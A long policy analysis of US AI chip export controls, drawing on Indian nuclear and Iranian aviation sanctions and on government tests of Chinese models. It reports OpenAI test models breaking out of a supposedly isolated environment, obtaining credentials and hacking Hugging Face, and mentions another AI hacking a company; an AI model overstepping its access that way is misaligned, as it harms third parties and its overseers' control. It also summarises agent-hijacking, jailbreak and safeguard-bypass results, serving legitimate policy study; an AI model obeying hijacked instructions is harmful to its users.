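India was never completely cut off from safety information. AERB's *International Co-operation* says that India had exchanged accident reports through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, since 1980. From 1989 it also took part in the CANDU Owners Group, an association of companies that ran Canadian-type reactors. In December 1999 India agreed to let the World Association of Nuclear Operators inspect its Narora plant, according to India Environment Portal's *India to allow world review of Narora N-plant* (1999).

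India did not always make much use of these contacts. In 1991 the owners' group sent 20 reports to India's operator and 92 to Pakistan's, which had only one such reactor, according to documents collected by David Martin, a Canadian anti-nuclear campaigner. But the group complained that Canada's export policy was impeding the flow of information between stations, so the control did have a drawback.

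The clearest loss of safety advice came after India's 1998 nuclear tests. Indian and American regulators had been planning joint work on fire protection, and the head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spoke at an Indian conference on fire safety in April, a month before the tests. VOA's *India, US Resume Cooperation on Nuclear Safety* reports that the United States then halted the cooperation and refused visas to Indian nuclear scientists. Fire safety was again on the agenda when contact resumed in 2003, according to Dawn's *US, India resume nuclear cooperation* (2003). No known accident resulted from the gap, but it is hard to see what the United States gained by withholding fire safety advice.

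Export controls probably also prolonged the danger at two Canadian-designed reactors in Rajasthan by delaying repairs. In 1997 nuclear specialists feared that the pressure tubes, which hold the fuel and hot coolant, might rupture. According to Business Standard's *Row Over N-Policy Stalls Repair Of Rajasthan Reactors* (1997), a Canadian company had offered to repair the reactors for $500 million, but a dispute over non-proliferation held up the work. The head of another Canadian firm, which had installed the reactors and wanted the contract, blamed both governments. India had already said it would replace the tubes in one reactor on its own if necessary, even if that took longer.

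### Iranian airliners without American parts

In 1995 the United States tightened its sanctions on Iran, which bar the sale of American aircraft and most parts to Iranian airlines. Foreign companies also generally cannot resell American parts to these airlines or install them on the airlines' planes. US officials can license exceptions for the safety of civil aviation.

In April 2005 a team of experts spent six days in Iran studying the effects on safety. Iran presented their findings to a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, in the Islamic Republic of Iran's *Continuity of the United States Trade Embargo on the Civil Aviation* (2006). The experts found that:

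- the approach radars at the Tehran and Shiraz airports had only one of their two channels working, because Iran could not buy parts;
- some American manufacturers no longer sent airlines their service bulletins, which tell operators about faults and how to fix them;
- the crews who checked Iran's landing systems from the air had lost access to their training simulator.

Foreign passengers shared some of these risks, since 23 foreign airlines used the same landing systems. The experts also described an accident that month in which a Boeing 707's landing gear broke and a child died. They expected the restrictions on maintenance to cause similar accidents, but the findings Iran quoted do not show that a missing part broke the gear.

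Iran calls this an ICAO report, but its standing is less clear. Khanlari, writing for the NATO Association of Canada, says the Iranian government commissioned it and Canadian researchers carried it out. ICAO's Economic Commission had discussed the embargo in 2004 but could not resolve the question.

Iranian officials have sometimes made the opposite case. Tasnim's *Iran among Top 10 Countries in Observing Flight Safety Standards* quotes the country's aviation chief saying ICAO inspectors had rated Iran above the world average on seven of eight measures. Such inspections mainly assess a government's rules and oversight, so a country can do well with an old fleet. In *Iran Aviation Survives 4 Years of Sanctions without Incident*, a later aviation chief said Iranian aircraft had made 6 million flights in nearly four years of renewed sanctions without an incident. That cannot be right, because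 a Caspian Airlines jet overran the runway at Mahshahr in January 2020 and stopped on a road. Officials have a reason to stress the danger if they want sanctions lifted, but also to deny it if they want people to keep flying.

The Washington Institute's *Iran's Aviation Accidents Aren't Caused by U.S. Sanctions* (2024) blames the Iranian government. It argues that officials and their relatives earned commissions on second-hand aircraft bought through front companies, and that Iran often did not apply for safety licences it could have had. It also discusses the May 2024 helicopter crash that killed President Ebrahim Raisi. The crew took off despite a forecast of bad weather, and the helicopter lacked a working emergency locator, which Iran could have bought from many countries.

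This explanation fits the Raisi crash well but the airlines less well. The same analysis acknowledges that few of the aircraft purchases planned after the 2015 nuclear deal went through, partly because banks still considered Iran too risky. The safety licences were not always available either. According to Iran's 2006 paper, Washington refused to let Boeing modify the engine mountings on five cargo jets. Their operator, Saha, belonged to Iran's air force, which may explain the refusal.

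The sanctions very probably made maintenance worse and cut Iran off from some knowledge of faults. It is harder to establish whether they also raised the accident rate, because the evidence does not separate their effect from the effect of poor management.

### When refusal keeps a machine out of use

A supplier can reply that the danger came from helping too much, because a machine nobody can operate cannot have an accident. Martin argues that India would probably have had to shut down both Rajasthan reactors if Canada had refused all help. But India was prepared to replace the tubes itself and was already building other reactors without Canada, so a complete refusal might have left it running the Rajasthan reactors with even less advice.

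Iran provides better evidence for the reply. Iran International cites a December 2025 report that about 60 percent of the country's passenger aircraft were grounded. Grounding removed the risk of those aircraft crashing. It also kept them from carrying weapons to Iran's allies, as some Iranian airlines have done. The rest had to keep flying, so airlines stripped other planes for parts or bought parts from smugglers. A lawyer quoted by Zawya (2011) thought US officials wanted to stop the planes from flying and had perhaps not considered that Iran might fly them with inadequate substitutes. Iran Air denied that it knowingly flew unsafe aircraft.

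A supplier's refusal works best as a safety measure when the machine cannot run without the supplier's help and the user has no substitute. If the user can improvise, the machine may keep running with poor maintenance.

### What could carry over to AI

A slower AI chip takes longer to reach an answer but, unlike a weak encryption key, need not make the result less secure. A closer parallel to weak encryption would be a supplier that gave foreigners weaker models for finding faults in software. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the best models may already find security flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If a programmer in India maintains software that American hospitals also use, withholding a better model from them could leave both countries exposed.

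The loss of safety advice could apply more directly to AI, because AI developers also need to hear about failures elsewhere, such as a new jailbreak. A supplier could keep sharing this advice while refusing to sell chips, much as nuclear operators exchanged accident reports after governments had stopped selling India reactors. Narora shows that the developer would also have to act on the warning.

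Maintenance is a weaker parallel, because a model's weights do not wear out with use as metal does. The risk is that software, including the software that controls the chips, keeps running without security updates. A supplier could limit a country's computing power and still let the country's existing data centres receive those updates.

Refusing to export chips could prevent a developer from building a dangerous model if the developer could not get enough compute elsewhere, but it could not shut down a model already running on the developer's own chips.

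## Whether the controls make AI development less safe

Chinese companies have developed AI under American chip controls since 2022, and government testers in the United States and Britain have examined several of their models. These tests are the most direct evidence on whether AI built under export controls is less safe. They are weaker evidence about third countries, which can usually buy American chips and have neither China's AI industry nor its rivalry with the United States.

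### Two opposed arguments

Supporters and critics of the controls each rely on three premises:

| Why controls might make AI safer | Why controls might make AI less safe |
|---|---|
| Fewer developers can build the most capable models, so fewer can misuse them or lose control of them. | Users who lose supervised models, or fear losing them, move to models that nobody supervises. |
| Everyone else gets the same abilities later, which gives defenders time to prepare. | Developers outside the bloc lose contact with safety research and testing. |
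| Buyers have to accept security conditions to get chips. | Rivals skip safety work in their hurry to catch up. |

Both arguments could be partly right. A control might delay a dangerous model by six months and also leave it with worse safeguards when it arrived. The net effect on safety would depend on what defenders did with the six months and how much harm better safeguards would have prevented.

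### How much time defenders get

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that delay gives defenders who have the strongest closed models time to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models 70 short cybersecurity tasks and had them attack simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The US Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers more subjects, including mathematics and software engineering. In April 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests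 DeepSeek chose to report, it seemed only about two months behind.

The gap in cybersecurity therefore narrowed while the controls were in force. The controls may still have worked, because Chinese developers might have caught up completely if they could have bought all the chips they wanted.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within a week of its release in July. One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

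The testers also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one would usually be harder to attack. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results compare the models' capabilities, not the help an ordinary customer would get.

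A few weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that it scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8 percent scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June 2026 directive. On ExploitBench it was still well behind, scoring 54.4 percent to Mythos 5's 78. Z.ai later released the weights, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Anthropic's chosen defenders therefore had Mythos 5 for only about three months before anyone could download a model as good at finding flaws.

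Third countries benefit from this time only if someone uses it to protect them. If American engineers fix a flaw in Linux, a hospital in Jakarta can install the update and be safer. But those engineers are unlikely to check software that only Indonesian hospitals use, and the June directive stopped Indonesians from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to check it themselves. Indonesians could still have used the time for ordinary precautions, because AI-run attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, as Woodward and Rogoyski note.

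The security conditions attached to chips address only some of the risks of AI development. Those in the AI Diffusion Rule mainly protected data centres against theft and diversion. They might have stopped a spy from stealing an Indian company's model, but the company could have met the conditions and still released a model that helped people write malware.

### What the safeguard tests found

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks. The largest differences in safety appeared under two kinds of attack.

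The first was hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

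GLM-5.2 did better the following summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

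However, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI simply asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. CAISI's and SaferAI's results are compatible if GLM-5.2 recognises malicious wording but does similar work when the request sounds neutral.

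Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either, but the joint assessment gives no refusal rate to set beside these results.

There is reason for some caution about CAISI's results, because it belongs to the department that writes the export controls, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." However, CAISI also published the results that were favourable to GLM-5.2. Together, the tests make it very likely that leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards than leading American ones, but they do not show that export controls are the reason. DeepSeek and Z.ai both worked under the controls, so something else must explain much of the difference between R1-0528 and GLM-5.2.

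### Other reasons for weak safeguards

One alternative explanation is that the Chinese models are open-weight. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users, but it loses these options once it publishes the weights. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, so its results leave out any protection DeepSeek adds to its own service.

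American open-weight models have the same problem. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compared two Chinese models and Nvidia's Nemotron with Claude Opus 4.8, and all three open models did worse. The study is weak evidence because Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned it, but it suggests that openness explains at least part of the gap.

It is also doubtful that the controls led Chinese companies to publish their weights. Meta pioneered open-weight models in the United States, and OpenAI, Nvidia and France's Mistral have released them too. Free weights attract users, some of whom may later pay for a hosted service. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. China's president, Xi Jinping, has also backed open weights. A chip shortage could still add to these motives, because a company that cannot serve all its customers gains more from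 letting them run the model themselves.

Chinese regulation is a third possibility. Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web, says China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse of biology or hacking. A developer could follow those rules closely and still leave the gaps that CAISI found in GLM-5.2.

### How developers compare on safety practice

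The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies rather than models. Seven experts graded nine developers using evidence on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection.

| Developer | Home of the company or its parent | Grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 |
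| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

The three highest scores support the case for keeping the most capable models with a few American companies. But access to chips does not seem to make a developer careful. France was a favoured partner under the Diffusion Rule, yet the French company Mistral came last, and xAI scored below two Chinese companies. The grades partly reflect how much a company discloses, and only the top five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire.

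None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and how it will respond. Z.ai also reported no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2. The index's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation, though they credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

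Other Chinese publications disclose more about risks. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it examined were in the "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks, a warning level that calls for stronger precautions. Moonshot's release notes for Kimi K3 warn that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous.

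In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The plan closely resembled Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. The delay was short, however, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people changed or used the model after its release.

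Still, Chinese developers can evidently learn from American safety practice without free access to American chips, because companies and testers publish much of it. One of the index's seven reviewers also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. This is evidence against the claim that chip controls cut developers off from safety work, at least in a country with as many researchers as China. A small team in Nairobi might find it harder to keep up through publications alone.

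There is very little evidence on developers in third countries. The index grades no company from India, the Gulf or South-East Asia. AISI picked the open models most likely to lead in cybersecurity, and CAISI has instructions to evaluate leading Chinese models, so neither had much reason to test a model like Sarvam's. CAISI could download Sarvam's weights and repeat the tests it ran on GLM-5.2, which would help Indian hospitals and banks more than further tests on DeepSeek.

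### Accidents at the leading American developers

If a few American companies have the most capable models, their accidents matter too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had been testing the models with reduced safeguards in an environment it thought was isolated. They got in after obtaining credentials and finding a previously unknown flaw. In August Meta said its AI had also hacked another company.

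Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models followed OpenAI's instructions and that OpenAI failed to contain them. They conclude that much of the near-term danger comes from how companies deploy and contain capable models.

Fewer frontier developers should still mean fewer such accidents, if the remaining developers are no more careless than the ones the controls exclude. American companies also disclosed these incidents, and a company that hides its accidents will look safer than it is. But the incidents weaken the assumption that American companies will handle capable models safely.

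### The argument that restriction displaces risk

Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2, because the safeguards of leading American models had stopped them from helping. It had turned to an open Chinese model because a supervised American one was unavailable for the job. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that government restrictions can have the same effect on a large scale. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, reasons roughly as follows:

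1. Most countries cannot train advanced models, so they rely on foreign services or on weights they can download.
2. A restriction removes some of these options but leaves the demand for AI in place.
3. Without a supervised alternative, users turn to informal channels, or to suppliers outside Western regulation.
4. Regulators and developers can see less of what happens there, so the risk continues where it is harder to detect.

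The argument mainly concerns limits on open-weight models. It fits the June 2026 directive fairly well, because that order removed two supervised models and left unsupervised ones available. It applies less directly to chip controls, because a Brazilian company that cannot buy enough chips may turn to an unsupervised model but may equally rent a supervised American one.

Gomes's evidence is suggestive at best. A smuggling network moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that some buyers evade the controls, but not how they used the chips. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Those employees were breaking their employers' rules, and many of the tools were probably supervised services such as ChatGPT. The two million models on Hugging Face are also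 available to Americans, so their number is weak evidence of what restrictions do.

Displacement can also leave the world safer if the substitute is much less capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Suppose that an attacker who succeeds in this can complete the simulated network attack 65 percent of the time, the average for the two most reliable closed models. The attacker's overall chance of success is then

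0.5 × 0.65 ≈ 0.33

If the attacker has to switch to Kimi K3, whose safeguards do not get in the way, the chance is

1 × 0.1 = 0.1

The switch would cut the attacker's chance of success by about two-thirds, though this is only a rough illustration because the numbers come from different tests. For easy tasks, the switch would instead raise the attacker's chance. If both models could do the task every time, the attacker would succeed half the time on the supervised model and every time on the open one. Displacement therefore becomes more dangerous as open models improve.

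Honest users who switch face a different risk. A shop that moves its customer-service agent to a model with weak protection against hijacking may expose its customers' passwords.

### Whether users switch because of the controls

There is some evidence that users are moving towards Chinese models, but little evidence of why. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. It also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many first-month downloads as OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American alternative that people can also run themselves.

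Price is another reason to switch to Chinese models. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chinese models would attract customers at these prices even if the US had never imposed export controls.

*The Batch*, an AI newsletter, argues in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* that open models become more attractive when the US government tightens its controls. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the June directive. The directive cannot have prompted the model's development, which must have begun months earlier, but it may have led some customers to choose Z.ai.

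### Whether rivals hurry

Chinese companies such as Z.ai have raced to match Mythos. In June the security company 360 announced that its own system had matched it. Axios describes Chinese developers as continuing to develop hacking skills while some American developers slow their releases. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after the model's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that such open models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But the Chinese companies compete for customers and prestige, and would have done so without export controls.

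American developers have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits, according to the Future of Life Institute, which named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. The companies made these changes despite a lead of several months over their Chinese rivals. Supporters of the controls could plausibly reply that American companies would feel even less able to pause if those rivals had more chips.

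### What evidence would decide it

Two governments have measured the delay, which makes it the best-supported part of either argument, but neither has measured how much of it the controls cause. Good evidence also shows that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, but it suggests that open release and Chinese regulation are at least as responsible as American policy. The claim that third-country developers will lose safety advice is still supported mainly by analogies with reactors and airliners. Chinese developers are rushing, but any connection between their haste and the controls is largely a guess.

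The November 2026 rule could be used to test for displacement, because it requires licences for chips going to Malaysia and Thailand but not to the Philippines. Cloud companies and Hugging Face could publish monthly figures, by country, for the use of supervised models and downloads of open ones. If use of unsupervised models grew much faster over the next year in the countries subject to the licence requirement than in similar countries that are not, the critics' case would be considerably stronger. The comparison would need to allow for differences in price and language, and for changes that began before November.

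Testers could separate the effect of openness from that of the controls by running the same safeguard tests on open-weight models from the United States, France, India and China. To measure the effect on accidents, they would also need incident reports from all four countries and usage figures for each model.

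## Terms that excluded countries could accept

It may take years to learn whether chip controls make AI safer, and the United States is unlikely to drop them in the meantime. Several designs would let it keep some control over compute while addressing at least some of the excluded countries' complaints about their lack of a say, unequal treatment and common safety. All of them would require the United States to give up some discretion.

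### Published criteria and a right of review

The easiest reform would keep the tiers but have BIS publish its tests for listing a country, tell each listed government which tests it had failed, and answer any appeal by a fixed date. A government that fixed the problem would come off the list. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend publishing both the criteria and the process, because unexplained orders push users towards rival suppliers.

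Such a reform would address much of the complaint about unequal treatment. It would do less to give excluded countries a say in the controls, since Malaysia could contest its listing but not the rule behind it.

BIS could no longer list a country without stating its reasons. It would object mainly that it needs to protect secret sources, but an independent reviewer with a security clearance could read the evidence and confirm that it supports the listing. The reviewer would presumably be American, which might not reassure Malaysian officials very much, but listings currently get no independent review.

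### Guaranteed access and notice

Woodward and Rogoyski also want dependent states to negotiate assurances like those countries seek for energy and defence supplies. A supplier would publish its grounds for cutting off a model, consult before acting and offer remedies afterwards. Contracts would give customers notice and time to move. Even during a general shutdown, developers would keep serving cybersecurity agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied states.

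That last provision would need to cover countries that aren't allies too, since a hospital in Jakarta needs protection from hackers as much as one in Lyon. With that change, guarantees would address the first step of the common-safety complaint, because countries that trust their access have less reason to build or switch.

The supplier would give up the power to act without warning, and would object that it sometimes needs that power to contain a dangerous jailbreak. A guarantee could allow immediate suspension in an emergency with a written decision afterwards, as Rasser proposes, and could require compensation if the danger turned out to be minor.

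Governments would still be relying on a promise, and the US abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule only four months after issuing it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to use at least two independent suppliers and to store the weights of an open model as a fallback. Running that model would also require chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president gave national security agencies similar instructions to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

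### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making chip imports depend on how a country regulates advanced AI. An International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear agency, would set safety and security standards and check whether countries met them. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that did not meet them. A country that later met the standards could ask for a new assessment.

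Belfield expects the agreement to develop in four phases:

1. Governments give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers document every transfer, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to verify a chip's location.
4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the agency's system.

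Belfield's proposed agreement would cover less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so most buyers would not notice it. It addresses the common-safety complaint more directly than the other designs do. The Diffusion Rule's security conditions were mainly about theft and diversion, whereas a country in Belfield's scheme would also have to make its developers assess risks and share the results of safety tests. Giving all excluded countries a way to regain access would also be fairer than making a deal with one country, as with India's nuclear exemption of 2008.

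Importing countries would give up some freedom over how they regulate AI. Belfield admits that critics may call the scheme an unfair division of the world, as they have called the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. A poor country might lack the specialists to run a certified system even if it agreed with every standard. Gomes, who favours a similar exchange of market access for verified safety, thinks countries in the Global South would need extra institutional support.

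The proposal is weakest in how it treats the countries that make the rules. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies, so India and Malaysia might have no vote on the standards they would have to meet. The United States itself might not meet those standards. Belfield's plan builds on American reporting requirements for large training runs, which Ansari notes Washington revoked in January 2025. Taiwan seems unlikely to refuse to ship chips to American companies because the United States falls short of the standards.

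### Limits set by a multilateral body

A different approach is to limit what anyone may train, including companies in the supplier state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement under which a coalition of countries would set thresholds for training compute, locate existing chips and monitor their use. The coalition would try to admit as many countries as possible. Those that stayed out could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans.

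Any fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel revise the thresholds regularly and use tests of models' abilities to decide when to change them.

A shared body could give excluded countries real influence, but only if they had votes. Brazil, for example, would gain little from joining a coalition in which Washington and Beijing had already set the limits. Common limits would also treat countries more equally than national caps do. The leading developers would give up the most, since they are the closest to any threshold worth setting.

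Most suppliers would object that such a body would be slow and that members could cheat. COCOM's consensus rule made its lists hard to change even among 17 friendly governments. A supplier could still be allowed to impose a restriction alone, but it would lapse after, say, 60 days unless the body approved it.

Cheating is harder to deal with. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing compute and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that can count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even if work began now, a treaty could not rely on them before 2032. The draft agreement would instead start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which few governments would welcome.

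### Chips that confirm their location

Checking where a chip is would be much easier. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who compared five kinds of location check with two colleagues. Only physical inspection and "ping-based" verification were secure and accurate enough. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did in every one of more than 10 million simulated scenarios.

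A ping works by timing. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip, which answers with a secret key that no other machine should have. The signal cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the time it takes sets a maximum distance. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most

300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km

away. China is more than 1,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be there. A slow network can make an honest chip look too far away, but it cannot make a smuggled one look closer. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to name a region but not a building.

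Smugglers could disconnect the chips, but the missing responses would show investigators where to look. To fake the responses, smugglers would probably have to extract a key from every chip, as Tao Burga points out in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

A location check cannot show who is using a chip. According to Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks would therefore help detect smuggling but not the renting that the November 2026 rule restricts.

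Location data from chips could replace some of the guesswork in deciding which countries are risky. If BIS shared the results, Malaysia could show that its chips had stayed in the country, or find out which importers had lied. In return, the buying country would have to let a foreign company or government check on equipment inside its borders.

### One order under three schemes

Suppose a company in India and another in Malaysia each want 1,500 H100s this year and 5,000 next year. Neither has a Chinese parent or Chinese customers. The three schemes below are the Diffusion Rule's country cap, the November 2026 rule's discretionary licence, and Burga's scheme, which would have tightened the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders.

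| Scheme | Indian company | Malaysian company |
|---|---|---|
| Country cap | 1,500: no licence. 5,000: licence, if the country is still under its cap | The same |
| Discretionary licence | No licence for either order, unless Washington adds India to the list | Licence for both orders |
| Verified chips | 1,500: no licence if BIS has certified the chips as secure; otherwise the limit is 200. 5,000: licence | The same |

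Under the cap, the second order would use a tenth of the country's three-year allowance. Ten companies with the same plans would together exceed the allowance, and the last to apply could not buy all the chips it planned to, however well it guarded them.

India does best under today's rule, because its companies can buy both orders without a licence or any monitoring. Verification would leave them worse off unless Washington also promised not to list India later. Malaysia has more to gain, because its company already needs a licence and cannot tell what would earn one. Under the rebuilding.tech proposal, it could get the first 1,500 chips by buying a certified model.

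The proposal also notes that the controls could be looser. The most generous version would drop quantity limits and let both companies buy as many chips as they liked, as long as the chips kept confirming their location. A supplier might hesitate to go that far, since the owner of 50,000 chips could train a powerful model without moving any of them. The supplier could instead require verified locations for ordinary purchases and Belfield's safety commitments for very large ones.

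### Leverage and control

A supplier would also lose leverage if it promised access to every country that met fixed conditions. G42 removed its Huawei equipment because Washington could deny it chips, and an automatic right to them would have given it less reason to agree. A supplier that wants leverage only for security could write such security demands into the general rule. A supplier that also wants investments or diplomatic favours would have to give up more leverage, though excluded countries have little reason to regret that.

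A government could accept the conditions to get the chips and then break them. Belfield answers that advanced chips go out of date quickly, so a government that cheated would lose access to the next generation. That deterrent is weaker if the government needs only one dangerous model.

Excluded countries can object that conditions are another form of control, since the supplier usually writes them, judges compliance and can add more later. India accepted American security around a weather computer in 1987 but refused to let Cray representatives watch its academics in 1992. Pinging a chip to check its location is far less intrusive than either, since it reveals roughly where the chip is but not what it is computing. Chips that reported their computations would be closer to having Cray representatives watch academics.

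Some designs go further than reporting. Burga's includes chips that slow down unless their licence is renewed. Washington could slow a Brazilian bank's chips from abroad by refusing a renewal, so the bank would lose the main benefit of owning them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the concern that built-in controls could reduce global trust in American technology, and renewable licences seem the most likely to do so.

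Buyers could reasonably accept location checks but refuse remote shutdown. They could also ask for a copy of the location data and for the same checks on chips in the United States and allied countries.

### What governments have taken up

Of these terms, location checks are the closest to being required. The Diffusion Rule listed them as one way for validated companies to prove that chips had not moved, though BIS never enforced the rule. Congress is now close to requiring something similar. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on December 3, 2026, to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as the chair's first sign of support for such measures.

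The Chip Security Act, in the version a House committee passed in March, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent to any foreign country (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The requirement would apply equally to Ireland and Malaysia, but neither country would get easier licensing in return under the provision. The department could choose periodic audits instead of location pings, and Rehman objects that an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

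The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia, one of its members, privately told a congressman that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Nvidia has since acted before the law requires it to. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company will require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to run its tracking software. Faisal adds that the US government could use the results for audits. Nvidia has given no start date. The requirement treats foreign providers unequally, since American providers are exempt from the monitoring, and no foreign government negotiated it.

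The other designs have had less success. Guarantees of access exist only as individual deals, such as the Emirates' list of approved buyers and the "trusted access" that Singapore is discussing with Washington. Ansari found in April 2026 that international proposals for governing compute, including Belfield's, were still ideas or at best in early negotiation. Congress is considering a new right to review licences for certain chip sales and block them within 30 days, but a country that BIS had refused could not use it.
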